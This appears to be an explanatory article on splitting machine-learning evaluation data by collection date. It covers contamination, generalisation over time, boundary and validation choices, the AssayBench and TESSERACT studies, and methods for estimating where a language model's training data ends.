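# Splitting evaluation data by collection date: preventing train-test contamination and testing generalisation over time

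## What a collection-date split is and the two things it is used for

A collection-date split, or time split, divides machine learning data by date. Developers train a model on items from up to a chosen date and test it on later items. The split can keep test questions out of the training data, since a question that nobody had yet written could not have been there. It can also show how well the model performs when the world has changed since its training period. Developers often give these reasons for using the split together, but they depend on different facts, so one can hold when the other doesn't.

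### Training, testing and the random split

A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's answers to a set of examples are close to the correct ones. A high score on those examples is little evidence that the model can answer new ones, because a model with enough parameters can store the answers. Developers therefore set aside some examples before training, called the test set, and score the model on those.

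Large language models are trained in stages. NVIDIA (2026) pre-trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained it further on examples of code, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. Next came reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts, and a last stage in which stronger "teacher" models guided it. Few groups can afford to pre-train a large model, so most take a pretrained one, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on data for their own task. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general text model with 149 million parameters, to sort incidents in the Global Terrorism Database into nine types of attack.

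Evaluators usually pick the test set at random. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trace this habit to an assumption of exchangeability, meaning that the items are independent draws from one distribution, so their order carries no information. A distribution here is the process that determines which kinds of item turn up, how often, and with which correct answers. If the assumption holds, the average error on the held-out items is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on new items from the same distribution.

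Test data do not always resemble the training data. In an early handwriting-recognition contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out Census samples did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later redivided the data to create MNIST, for years the standard beginner's dataset. Its training and test sets each included both groups but had no writers in common. This made the test data resemble the training data, but it did not make a system trained on Census workers' writing better at reading students' writing.

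Reshuffling dated data cannot make a test match actual use, because a model always trains on past data and is used on later data. For online systems, Google's teaching material for developers suggests collecting 30 days of data, training on days 1 to 29 and testing on day 30, so that the test reproduces the lag between training and use. Google cautions that this works best with tens of millions of examples, and that in smaller projects the training and test sets end up with quite different distributions. Whether that difference is a defect depends on what the split is for.

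### The time split defined

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of five datasets that span several years each, give a formal version. Divide time into periods $1, \dots, T$. Each period $t$ has its own distribution $P_t$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct answer. The training and test distributions are then mixtures of these:

$$P^{tr} = \sum_t \lambda^{tr}_t P_t, \qquad P^{ts} = \sum_t \lambda^{ts}_t P_t$$

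The weights $\lambda_t$ give the share of items that come from each period. A time split fixes a boundary $t_s$. Training uses only periods with $t \le t_s$, and testing uses only periods with $t > t_s$, so no period has nonzero weight in both mixtures.

In the same notation, a random split gives both mixtures the same weights, so $P^{tr} = P^{ts}$ however much the $P_t$ differ from one another. Even if the world changed completely halfway through the data, the test set would still match the training set. A score from a random split therefore carries little information about the effect of time.

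Distribution shift means that $P^{tr}$ and $P^{ts}$ differ. Since $P_t$ covers inputs and answers together, a change in either can cause the shift. One Wild-Time task is to classify American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013 by the student's gender, with the boundary at 1970. There, the input changes most, through differences in hair, clothes and the style of the photograph. Another task is to predict a research paper's subject category from its title. "Neural network attack" used to suggest computer security and later suggested machine learning, so the correct answer for the same words has changed.

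The definition does not guarantee a shift, and Yao and colleagues explicitly allow $P_t = P_{t-1}$. But because they included only datasets where scores fell substantially, their benchmark is a poor guide to how often time matters.

In-distribution (ID) test items come from the same periods as the training data but were not used in training. Yao and colleagues held back 10% of the examples from each training period for this purpose, and 20% for two hospital tasks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) items come from periods absent from training. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different model designs age, applies the same rule to a model trained on data up to slice $i$ and tested on slice $j$. If $j \le i$, only the 30% of the slice that the researchers set aside can be used for testing. If $j > i$, the whole slice can be used, since none of it was used in training. Any later decline is measured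 against the ID score. Both labels depend only on date, so an OOD item can look just like many of the training items.

### A barrier and a test of generalisation

*Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers* (2025) uses a collection-date split for both purposes. The task is to predict temperature and humidity inside containers. The researchers made sixteen splits, each with one month as the test set and earlier measurements as training data. A container's measurements counted as training data only if its journey was complete before the cutoff. They say this design removes the possibility of contamination and simulates how real systems work. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise confines training to the years 1850 to 2014, both to get a rigorous out-of-distribution test and to avoid contamination.

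As a barrier against contamination, the split relies on the assumption that neither a test item nor anything that gives away its answer existed when the training data was gathered. This barrier became more necessary as training sets grew. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network on algorithm selection, advises assuming that some models were trained on all the data available at the time. Test data for those models must then be either secret or newer than the model. The barrier would work just as well if the data had the same distribution in every period.

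A collection-date split tests generalisation only if the data from the period after the boundary, taken as a whole, has a different distribution from the data before it. Otherwise, the later items are just a new in-distribution test set, and a developer learns about as much from a good score on them as from a good score on a random split.

For example, a water company might train a model to sort customers' messages by subject, using messages up to 30 June. If it launches a phone app on 1 August, many of the messages from then on will be about the app.

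| Date | Message | Already in the training data? | Has the distribution changed by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | "The meter reads 4,130 but my bill says 4,310." | Yes, as a training item | – |
| 9 July | "Brown water from the kitchen tap on Mill Lane since this morning." | No | No |
| 20 September | The March message again, word for word, from a customer still waiting for a reply | Yes, as a copy | Yes |
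| 3 October | "The app shows that I used no water yesterday." | No | Yes |

The July message is new, so the model can't have seen it in training, but people complained about brown water all spring, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model can handle change. The September message comes from a different period and carries the OOD label, but the model may get it right only because the March copy was in its training data. Only the October message serves both purposes. If the company wants a fair score on ordinary messages, it can use July and October together. If it wants to know whether the model will still work after the app launches, including the July messages will inflate the score, and a test set made up entirely of July messages would be useless even if none of them were in the training data.

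Contamination, then, is a fact about particular items, and one looks for it by searching the training data. Shift is a fact about periods, and one looks for it by comparing them. Thomas and colleagues did this for web text. They pretrained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three large web collections and measured the excess loss

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the prediction error on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$. Subtracting $L(t,t)$ allows for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict than others'. The excess was smallest for neighbouring years and grew with the gap, more so when the training year came first. So for general web text the claim behind the generalisation test is sound. But part of the change came from the collecting and not from the web. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections,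 widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A split by collection date mixes that sort of change with changes in what people write.

### The two dates of a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model has two training cutoff dates, $t_f$ for the last item in its fine-tuning data and $t_b$ for the last item in its base model's training data. The barrier against contamination is complete only for test items later than both, or $\max(t_f, t_b)$. The person who builds the split controls $t_f$ but usually has to take $t_b$ on trust.

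Meher's classifier shows that a split can test generalisation over time without guaranteeing against contamination. Its fine-tuning data consists of 170,623 incidents from before 2017, and its test set of 37,709 incidents from 2017 onward, in a database that stops at 2020. The base model came out in late 2024, after pre-training on 2 trillion tokens that, as Meher remarks, inevitably included much conflict reporting. Every test event was some years old by then, so although the fine-tuning data held no labels for those events, the pre-training data may well have included news stories about them. Meher's stated reason for the split is that researchers want to code new events, not fill gaps within an old period, and the design is sensible for that purpose.

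De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) added a second test set to *AssayBench* to address the same problem. The benchmark uses CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find which ones affect some trait of a cell, and models must rank the genes. Screens published before 2021 form the training set, those from 2021 form the validation set (for choosing settings during development), and later ones form the main test set, which measures generalisation to later screens. Language models have probably seen much of that literature in pre-training, so the researchers also collected 19 screens from after September 2025. On these, the language models' performance fell more than that of a small predictor trained on the benchmark's own data. De Brouwer and colleagues take this as consistent with the idea that earlier exposure explains part of the language models' lead. The evidence is thin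 because there are only 19 screens, and 17 of them belong to one class of trait that makes up about 12% of the main test set, so the two sets differ in more than their dates.

A test can also be free of pre-training contamination without measuring generalisation over time. NVIDIA gives September 2025 as the end of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data. Suppose a team collects messages from January to June 2026, fine-tunes the base model (which has had only pre-training) on a random 90% of them, and tests it on the rest. If the published date is right (such dates are not always reliable), the pre-training cannot have contaminated the test. But the fine-tuning and test messages come from the same months, so the result is an in-distribution (ID) score.

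The version the team starts from also matters, because the finished Nemotron model has post-training data up to May 2026, eight months past the end of pre-training. In 2023, the model page that carries Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* already showed a similar gap, with pre-training data up to September 2022 and some tuning data up to July 2023. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a report on a physics olympiad exam, explains that pre-training is so expensive that companies commonly build several releases on one pretrained model and add newer data only in the later stages. An exam held after the knowledge cutoff, the date a developer gives as the end of the training data, can therefore still be in the training data if it came out before the model did. The researchers accept that this risk applies to their own perfect score.

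### The same questions and the same kind of question

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of contamination in *LiveBench*, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions. Test set contamination means that the benchmark's own questions and answers are in the training data, which is what most writers mean by "contamination". Task contamination means that the training and test distributions are similar, so the model has trained on the same kind of question. Their example is the AMC, an American school mathematics contest. If a model trains on the 2023 contest and is tested on the 2024 one, its training data includes many similar questions but none of the test questions. White and colleagues call this "fair game", since many developers train on contest problems and test on new ones.

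Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, agree that this practice is not malpractice, but show that it distorts comparisons between models. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which audits a mixture of fine-tuning data, makes the same distinction between related tasks and leaked items, and its audit shows how hard the distinction can be to apply. A search for shared wording flagged 20.77% of the items in one set of hard mathematics problems, but the researchers do not count every match as contamination without closer inspection.

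A date boundary guards only against test set contamination. The 2024 contest paper falls after a boundary at the end of 2023, but it is still the same contest at the same level. White and colleagues call this kind of similarity between training and test data task contamination. It is acceptable when the split is used only as a barrier, but it is the main worry when the split is used to measure generalisation, because an OOD test is supposed to avoid such similarity. They take some precautions against it: they keep the code that generates their questions private, change it at each update and hold new questions back for a month. They don't claim a complete barrier either. Nearly all the questions in their 2024 version dated from June of that year or later, but some coding problems dated from as far back as November 2023 and the AMC questions were light rewordings of that month's paper, so they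 expected a limited part of the benchmark to be contaminated for every recent model.

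## Choosing the dates and assigning the data

### Which date counts

Most items have more than one date. Suppose a pipe bursts on 28 June and a customer writes to the water company about it on 30 June. The company publishes the complaint on its help page on 3 July, an engineer exports the month's messages on 5 July, and a clerk labels this one "leak" on 20 July. If the boundary is the end of 30 June, the complaint belongs in the training set by its event or message date, but in the test set by its publication, collection or labelling date.

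For keeping answers out of a language model's training data, the relevant date is the first day the item, or anything that gives away its answer, was public. A research result therefore dates from its preprint, even if the journal article came out a year later. For measuring how well a model copes with change, the date of the event or of the writing is usually better, because it shows which conditions shaped the item. The collection date is often the easiest to get, but it can mislead for both purposes. If an archive scans a 1990 letter in 2026, the pages reflect the conditions of 1990 and may have been public before the scan. The labelling date also matters, because nobody can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist yet.

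A split imitates real use only if each training item's label existed by the boundary and the model would have received each test item after the boundary. The burst-pipe message fails both conditions, so it should be left out of the training and test sets. The container-monitoring study applied the first condition by training only on journeys that had ended before the cutoff.

The choice of date can also change the kinds of items in the test set. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes an initial plan to sort trials by start date and use the earliest 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. But the data included only trials that had already ended, so a trial that began late in the period could be included only if it was short, and the test set would have been full of short trials. The paper sorts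 by completion date instead. This removes that bias, but some of the test trials began well before the boundary, so the test partly measures performance on older trials.

Timestamps can also be wrong. In *TESSERACT*, a study of how experiments that mishandle dates distort the scores of Android malware detectors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used the date field recommended by their dataset's creators. They compared this date for 25,000 apps with the day each app first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and the two always matched. They advise discarding impossible dates, such as those in the future, and looking for apps that use features introduced after their stated date.

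### The boundary and the gap

An early boundary leaves more test data, covering a longer period, while a late one leaves more and newer training data. Some developers split the data by share, which guarantees a test set of a known size. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) orders chemical compounds by registration and publication date and divides them 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. Other developers split at a calendar date, which is easier to compare with a model's knowledge cutoff or a known change in the world. If the water company sets its boundary just before the app launch, it tests the effect of the launch. If it waits until September, the training set will include some messages about the app. Either can be reasonable, but the company should decide before it sees any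 scores, since trying several boundaries and keeping the one with the best scores is a way of fitting the test set.

The test period also needs enough items, and more if the developer wants to track the score over time. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend the shortest time slots that still hold enough items for a sound estimate. Their rule of thumb is at least 1,000 items per slot, which meant using monthly slots for their data.

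Some developers leave a gap by discarding items from just after the boundary. This makes it less likely that items on either side describe the same event, since messages about one burst pipe can go on for a week. A gap also reflects the delay in real use, where a team needs time to label data, train a model and release it, so the model is never up to date on its first day. However, a gap makes the model older than it has to be.

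In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) measured how much such a lag lowers scores on *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of dated tables for tasks such as predicting house prices and delivery times. They kept the validation and test sets the same and moved the training data closer to the test period, which improved scores by 1.62% on average across three kinds of model. The gain was largest, 2.19%, for a model that predicts by looking up similar training items. A gap should therefore be about as long as the real delay before release or as long as single events tend to last, whichever is longer. A longer gap understates what the model can do.

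### Where the validation data comes from

Researchers use validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so it has to come from before the boundary. They usually take either the latest slice of the training period or a random sample from that whole period.

Validating on the latest slice of data resembles the test, because the model trains on the past and the developer picks whatever works best on the near future. *TabReD* uses this approach. But the newest data, which is probably the most useful, is then left out of training. *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications* (2023) reports the same drawback for test sets. Models built with a chronological split did worse than models built with a stratified one, which the researchers attribute to the missing recent data. The model a developer evaluates is therefore often worse than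 the one they could release after retraining on all the data.

Cai and Ye found that using a random validation set instead of the latest slice improved scores by 2.17% on average across eleven methods, with the test period unchanged. It also raised the standard deviation of the scores by 154% on average, though the increase came largely from a few methods, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, which use decision trees.

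They attributed the latest slice's poor performance to the training lag and to what they call validation bias. This bias arises because the validation slice is closer in time to the training data than the test period is, so validation favours settings that work at short range. Reducing the bias with the same training and test sets gained 0.59%. Their design trains on data right up to the boundary and validates on earlier data, about as far before the training data as the test period is after it. It matched the random split's gain, at 2.18%, and the standard deviation rose by only 17%.

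Validating on the past works if going back a year changes the data about as much as going forward a year. Cai and Ye compared time slices and found this roughly true of their datasets. But when they tested it directly, moving the validation set to the other side of the training data lowered performance by 0.91%, and the result depended heavily on the dataset. Validating on the past would fail for the water company, because old messages can't show how a model will handle an app that did not yet exist.

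Suárez-Barro and colleagues also argue for random validation, in their case when the test set is built to be chemically unlike the training set. They reason that a validation set built the same way would differ from the training data in its own way and could bias the choice of settings. The same argument applies to time splits when the latest slice is unusual. But a random validation score measures in-distribution performance, so it may be good enough for choosing between settings but is a poor forecast of performance after the boundary.

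Pendlebury and colleagues avoid part of the dilemma. They used the last four of their twelve months of training data to choose what share of the training apps should be malware, then retrained on all twelve months with that share, so the final model also learned from the newest data. This method works for any setting that carries over to a new training run. It works less well for early stopping, because the final run has no held-out data for deciding when to stop.

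### One boundary or several

With a single fixed boundary, everyone tests on the same items, so results from different groups are comparable, but the score describes only one period. A fixed time split also rules out cross-validation (repeating the test with a different part of the data held out each time), so Suárez-Barro and colleagues train each model five times with different random seeds and treat the spread as an equivalent estimate of variability. It isn't equivalent, because the seeds change only the random choices made in training. The test compounds are the same in all five runs, so the spread doesn't measure how the score would differ on another set of compounds or in another period. *TabReD* averages over three data splits as well as fifteen seeds, and reports that the spread between seeds was generally larger on later data than on random test sets.

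A moving boundary gives a score for each of several periods, as in the container study, which had sixteen test months. It also suits a system that its owners retrain regularly. It takes more computing, and the scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap. If each training set includes everything up to its boundary, later models also have more data, so a rising score may be weak evidence that the later months were easier. A training window of fixed length avoids this but discards old data. For a fine-tuned model, a boundary guards against contamination only if it is later than the base model's training data.

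Evaluators can also fix the training boundary and divide the test period into slots to measure how one model's performance changes on later data. A moving boundary instead measures how well a regularly updated system performs on new data.

### AssayBench and its last 19 screens

AssayBench, the gene-ranking benchmark, shows how these decisions combine. De Brouwer and colleagues sort by year of publication and use one fixed boundary in their main test:

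| Set | Published | Benchmark entries | Distinct screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Before 2021 | 1,349 | 1,206 |
| Validation | 2021 | 218 | 143 |
| Test | After 2021 | 334 | 216 |
| Extra test for language models | After September 2025 | 19 | 19 |

There are more entries than screens because one screen can yield up to three entries: one for genes that increase a trait, one for genes that decrease it, and one for both together. Entries from the same screen are not independent, so the test set has fewer than 334 independent examples. When De Brouwer and colleagues merged repeats of an experiment into one entry, they put it in the test set if any of the repeats belonged there, which keeps test results out of the training data.

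The validation year also acts as a gap, so a model trained only on the training set is a full year out of date when the test period begins. 2021 was an unusual year. Screens for cell growth and survival make up about 70% of the training set but only 16% of the validation set and 13% of the test set. Responses to drugs and other chemicals make up 73% of the validation set and 43% of the test set, while infection screens rise from 8% to 32%.

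Settings tuned to 2021 therefore often failed later. The benchmark's main score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Automatic prompt optimisation raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.156 to 0.192 on the validation set, but its test score fell from 0.145 to 0.141. An automated search for ways to combine models' answers gained up to about 25% on the validation set and almost nothing on the test set. The researchers then simplified the combination to three equally weighted models, which scored 0.163 on the test set, against 0.157 for Gemini 3 Pro alone. They had already seen earlier versions' test results by then, so this small gain is weaker evidence than it would have been on a first attempt.

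The 19 latest screens are the cleanest for language models and also the least precise. If the screens are independent and their scores have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average over $n$ screens is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

De Brouwer and colleagues give no error bars, so this example assumes $s = 0.10$. The 95% margin is then about ±0.011 for 334 independent entries and ±0.048 for 19. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.111 on the 19 screens, so the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.16. That range includes its main test score of 0.157, so the fall of nearly a third could be partly or even wholly due to chance.

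The true margin is probably wider, because the 19 screens come from only five publications, and screens from one laboratory tend to share cells and methods. If the correlation between screens from the same publication were 0.5, the 19 screens would provide about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about ±0.075.

Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because every model is tested on the same screens and much of the variation cancels out. But Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.4 by only 0.013 on this set. With 19 independent screens, that lead would be distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of the difference between the two models across screens were below about 0.027. The 32% gain from fine-tuning the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 1% on the main test, should be treated with the same caution. De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add new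 screens every quarter, which will help most if the screens come from many different laboratories.

### When the classes come from different periods

A plain time split can fail when the items in one class are older than those in another. *It's about Time* (2023), a study of rumour detection on social media, found this problem in two of its four datasets, Twitter 16 and Weibo. The rumours and non-rumours in these datasets do not overlap in time, so any single boundary date would leave at least one side with only one class.

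The researchers used a *stratified chronological split* instead. They sorted the rumours by date and put the earliest 70% in the training set, the next 10% in the development set and the last 20% in the test set, then did the same for the non-rumours. Each set therefore has the same class proportions as the full dataset, and within each class the training posts are the earliest.

If each class is split by date separately, the training set can contain posts written after test posts from another class. Suppose all the rumours are from January to June and all the non-rumours from July to December. The training set then has non-rumours from October, months after the June rumours in the test set. Worse, the model can learn the date instead of the label. Words that were common in autumn and rare in spring would predict non-rumours just as well in the test set, where the classes are also months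 apart, so a high score would not show that the model can recognise a rumour.

If the two classes were collected over different periods, no split, random or by date, will fix the problem. The remedy is to collect both classes from the same months, or to keep only the months in which both occur. One check is to predict the label from the date alone. If that works nearly as well as the model does, the model's score is weak evidence that it has learned anything beyond differences between the periods.

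Where the classes do overlap, stratifying is a matter of judgement. In PHEME, another of the datasets, the plain chronological split put only 72 rumours in the development set, while the stratified split put 197 there. The larger number gives steadier estimates, but forcing the same class shares on every period hides any real change in how common rumours are, which a model would have to handle in use.

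### TESSERACT

Pendlebury and colleagues combined these concerns into three constraints on malware experiments:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test slot, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period. The same should hold in training, where a mismatch can teach the model irrelevant cues.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in the real world.

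TESSERACT used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, with 2014 for training and the next two years for testing. It set the share of malware at 10%, since estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%. An app counted as harmless if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged it and as malware if at least four did. Apps flagged by one to three programs, about 13% of the archive sampled, were left out, so even the strictest test is probably easier than real use. The data stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

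They tested two well-known detectors. DREBIN draws a linear boundary through a long list of an app's features, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls system functions. The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid and used DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes the same features as DREBIN. With 10% malware in both training and test sets, the F1 scores were:

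| Design | DREBIN, to 2016 | MaMaDroid, to 2016 | DREBIN, to 2018 | DeepDrebin, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, dates ignored | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test set includes apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All dates consistent | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

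Malware comes in families of near-identical variants. Cross-validation probably puts at least one member of each family in the training set, whereas in real use whole families are new to the detector. Testing on apps older than the training data has a similar effect, because the training set often contains a later variant from the same family. When the malware and benign apps come from different periods, a detector can separate them by the system functions that existed at the time, which is the same problem as with the rumours.

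In the 2018 study, both wrongly dated designs inflated the scores. But in the extended study, the design with mismatched classes gave DREBIN 0.30, below the 0.47 it scored in the consistent design. A date cue helps only if the test set pairs the same classes with the same sorts of dates as the training set does; otherwise it misleads the model. So readers can't treat a score from such a design as an upper limit.

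The third constraint matters as much as the dates. In the first study, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 when both the training and test sets were 90% malware, even though all the dates were in the correct order. A detector can raise few false alarms when the test set contains few harmless apps, so precision rises whether or not the detector has improved.

To compare detectors that age at different rates, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the *area under time*, or AUT. It is an average over the test slots in which the first and the last count half. With scores $f_1, \dots, f_N$ in $N$ successive slots,

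$$AUT = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}.$$

A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, with the first and last scores halved. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network. MaMaDroid would have ranked first on the best figures in the original papers, and cross-validation on the new data gave DREBIN and the neural network similar scores.

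Monthly retraining, which in effect moves the boundary between training and test data forward each month, raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's to 0.68. These scores are closer to an upper bound than to what to expect in practice, because the retraining required labels for all 71,988 apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions (709 apps) still raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.71.

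An AUT is an average, so it can hide changes in which model is ahead, and it depends on how long the test runs. Kan and colleagues found the neural network ahead of DREBIN by 0.64 to 0.61 after 24 months, but after 48 months the two were nearly level, at 0.49 and 0.50. The network led only in the second year, and DREBIN led in the other three. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the AUT over shorter windows as well.

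They also found less drift outside Android. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. One for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks, which may have been too short for much to change.

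## Finding where the base model's training data ends

### A base model newer than the test period

A team can split its own data correctly and still start from a base model whose pre-training data covers the test period. This may be true of Meher's conflict-event classifier, because its base model, ModernBERT, came out years after the events in the test set. If the pre-training data included a news report of a 2018 kidnapping, for example, ModernBERT would already have been trained on text that identified both the event and its type.

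Meher treats this exposure as an advantage, since a base model already trained on so much conflict news has less to gain from specialised pre-training. Meher raises contamination only for commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Among the paper's limitations, Meher mentions that attack patterns may have changed after 2016, but not that the base model's training data may include coverage of the test events.

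None of this shows that the score is inflated, and two of Meher's results suggest that any inflation is modest. ConfliBERT, pre-trained on only 33 million tokens of conflict-related text, scored 79.34%, against 75.46% for the ModernBERT classifier. Gemini 3 Flash, whose training data probably includes far more about these events than either of the other models' data, scored only 65.85% on a sample of 2,000 events, without fine-tuning. Neither comparison isolates the effect of contamination, because ConfliBERT's training text may also include material from the test years and Gemini had no training in the database's labelling rules.

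The base model's training data matters even if it contained none of the test labels. News from 2017 to 2020 would have exposed the model to groups, places and tactics that were new at the time, so the test period was probably more familiar to the finished classifier than the split suggests. Checking this would require events from after ModernBERT's release, but the database stops at 2020.

### What a stated cutoff covers

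Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against relying on a base model's published knowledge cutoff to find where its training data ends. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to help anyone separate training data from test data. The date may cover only pre-training, and the user preference data that developers collect later adds some newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no date.

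Some developers give more than one cutoff date. Anthropic states February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 for its training data as a whole. Only the later date matters for keeping test items out of training. Second-hand lists can also disagree. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models generate research ideas, gives June 2024, while LLMLagBench, a 2025 benchmark of model cutoffs, gives July 2024.

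The system prompt, the instructions a company places before a conversation, can also give a model newer facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Evaluators can avoid this by writing their own system prompt.

Asking the model doesn't reliably establish where its training data ends either. Paleka and colleagues asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that they had met in San Francisco on 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. Paleka and colleagues caution that they can't confirm that later data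 leaked into training. In October, the press had already discussed a possible November visit, so the model may have guessed the most likely date. But the example does show that a model's denial can depend on the cutoff given in the prompt.

### Measuring a cutoff with dated questions

Evaluators can instead ask about events from successive weeks or months and see where the answers get worse. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. They generated candidate questions from news stories and hand-picked those that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with a reference answer. An algorithm then looked for changepoints, dates at which the average mark shifts abruptly, and it can find several in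 one model.

Claude Sonnet 4 had two changepoints. Its average mark fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pre-training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of later data. However, 12 of the 35 models they list, from nine companies, have their first changepoint in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase that month, so a shared cause seems more plausible, such as harder questions from that date on or thinner coverage of later events in the web data they all use.

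Refusals complicate the measurement, because developers often train models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff, even if the model could answer them. Pęzik and colleagues therefore counted refusals separately. For the GPT-4o version in the Biden–Xi example, they found a single changepoint, on 29 October 2023, in line with OpenAI's declared cutoff. But the model refused 99% of questions about later events, so the result can't show whether it could have answered them.

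In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this problem by using multiple-choice questions about finance in China and the United States, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit the monthly scores with a line that is flat at a high level, falls steadily, and is then flat at a low level, and they report the first month at the low level. They repeat this on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much that month depends on the choice of questions.

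| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge); July 2025 (all training data) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 (January 2025 for some domains) | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
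| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra reached its low level in June, so by this fit its training data still included some information about May, the month after its stated cutoff. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that its data extends up to three months past the stated date, but this is less certain, as some resampled dates go back to March, which would be consistent with OpenAI's statement.

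Both methods find where most of a model's knowledge ends. Preventing contamination requires knowing the last date of anything in the training data, which can be much later. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date is February 2025, but Anthropic says the training data runs to July. An evaluator who trusted the measurement would accept about five months of test items that the training data may cover. GPT-OSS-120B has a similar gap, with a measured drop in September 2023 and a stated cutoff in mid-2024. When the measured date is earlier than the stated one, as with both these models, test items from between the two dates are still unsafe. A measured date later than the stated one is a good reason to distrust the stated date.

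### Different cutoffs for different sources

A model's knowledge can also end at different times for different sources. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If $r_m$ is the version of source $r$ from month $m$, the effective cutoff is

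$$\hat t_r = \arg\min_m \overline{\mathrm{PPL}}(r_m),$$

the month with the lowest average perplexity.

For the RedPajama models, this month was in mid-2019, even though their developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, because new web crawls pick up many old copies. Developers' methods for removing duplicates often miss copies that differ only slightly.

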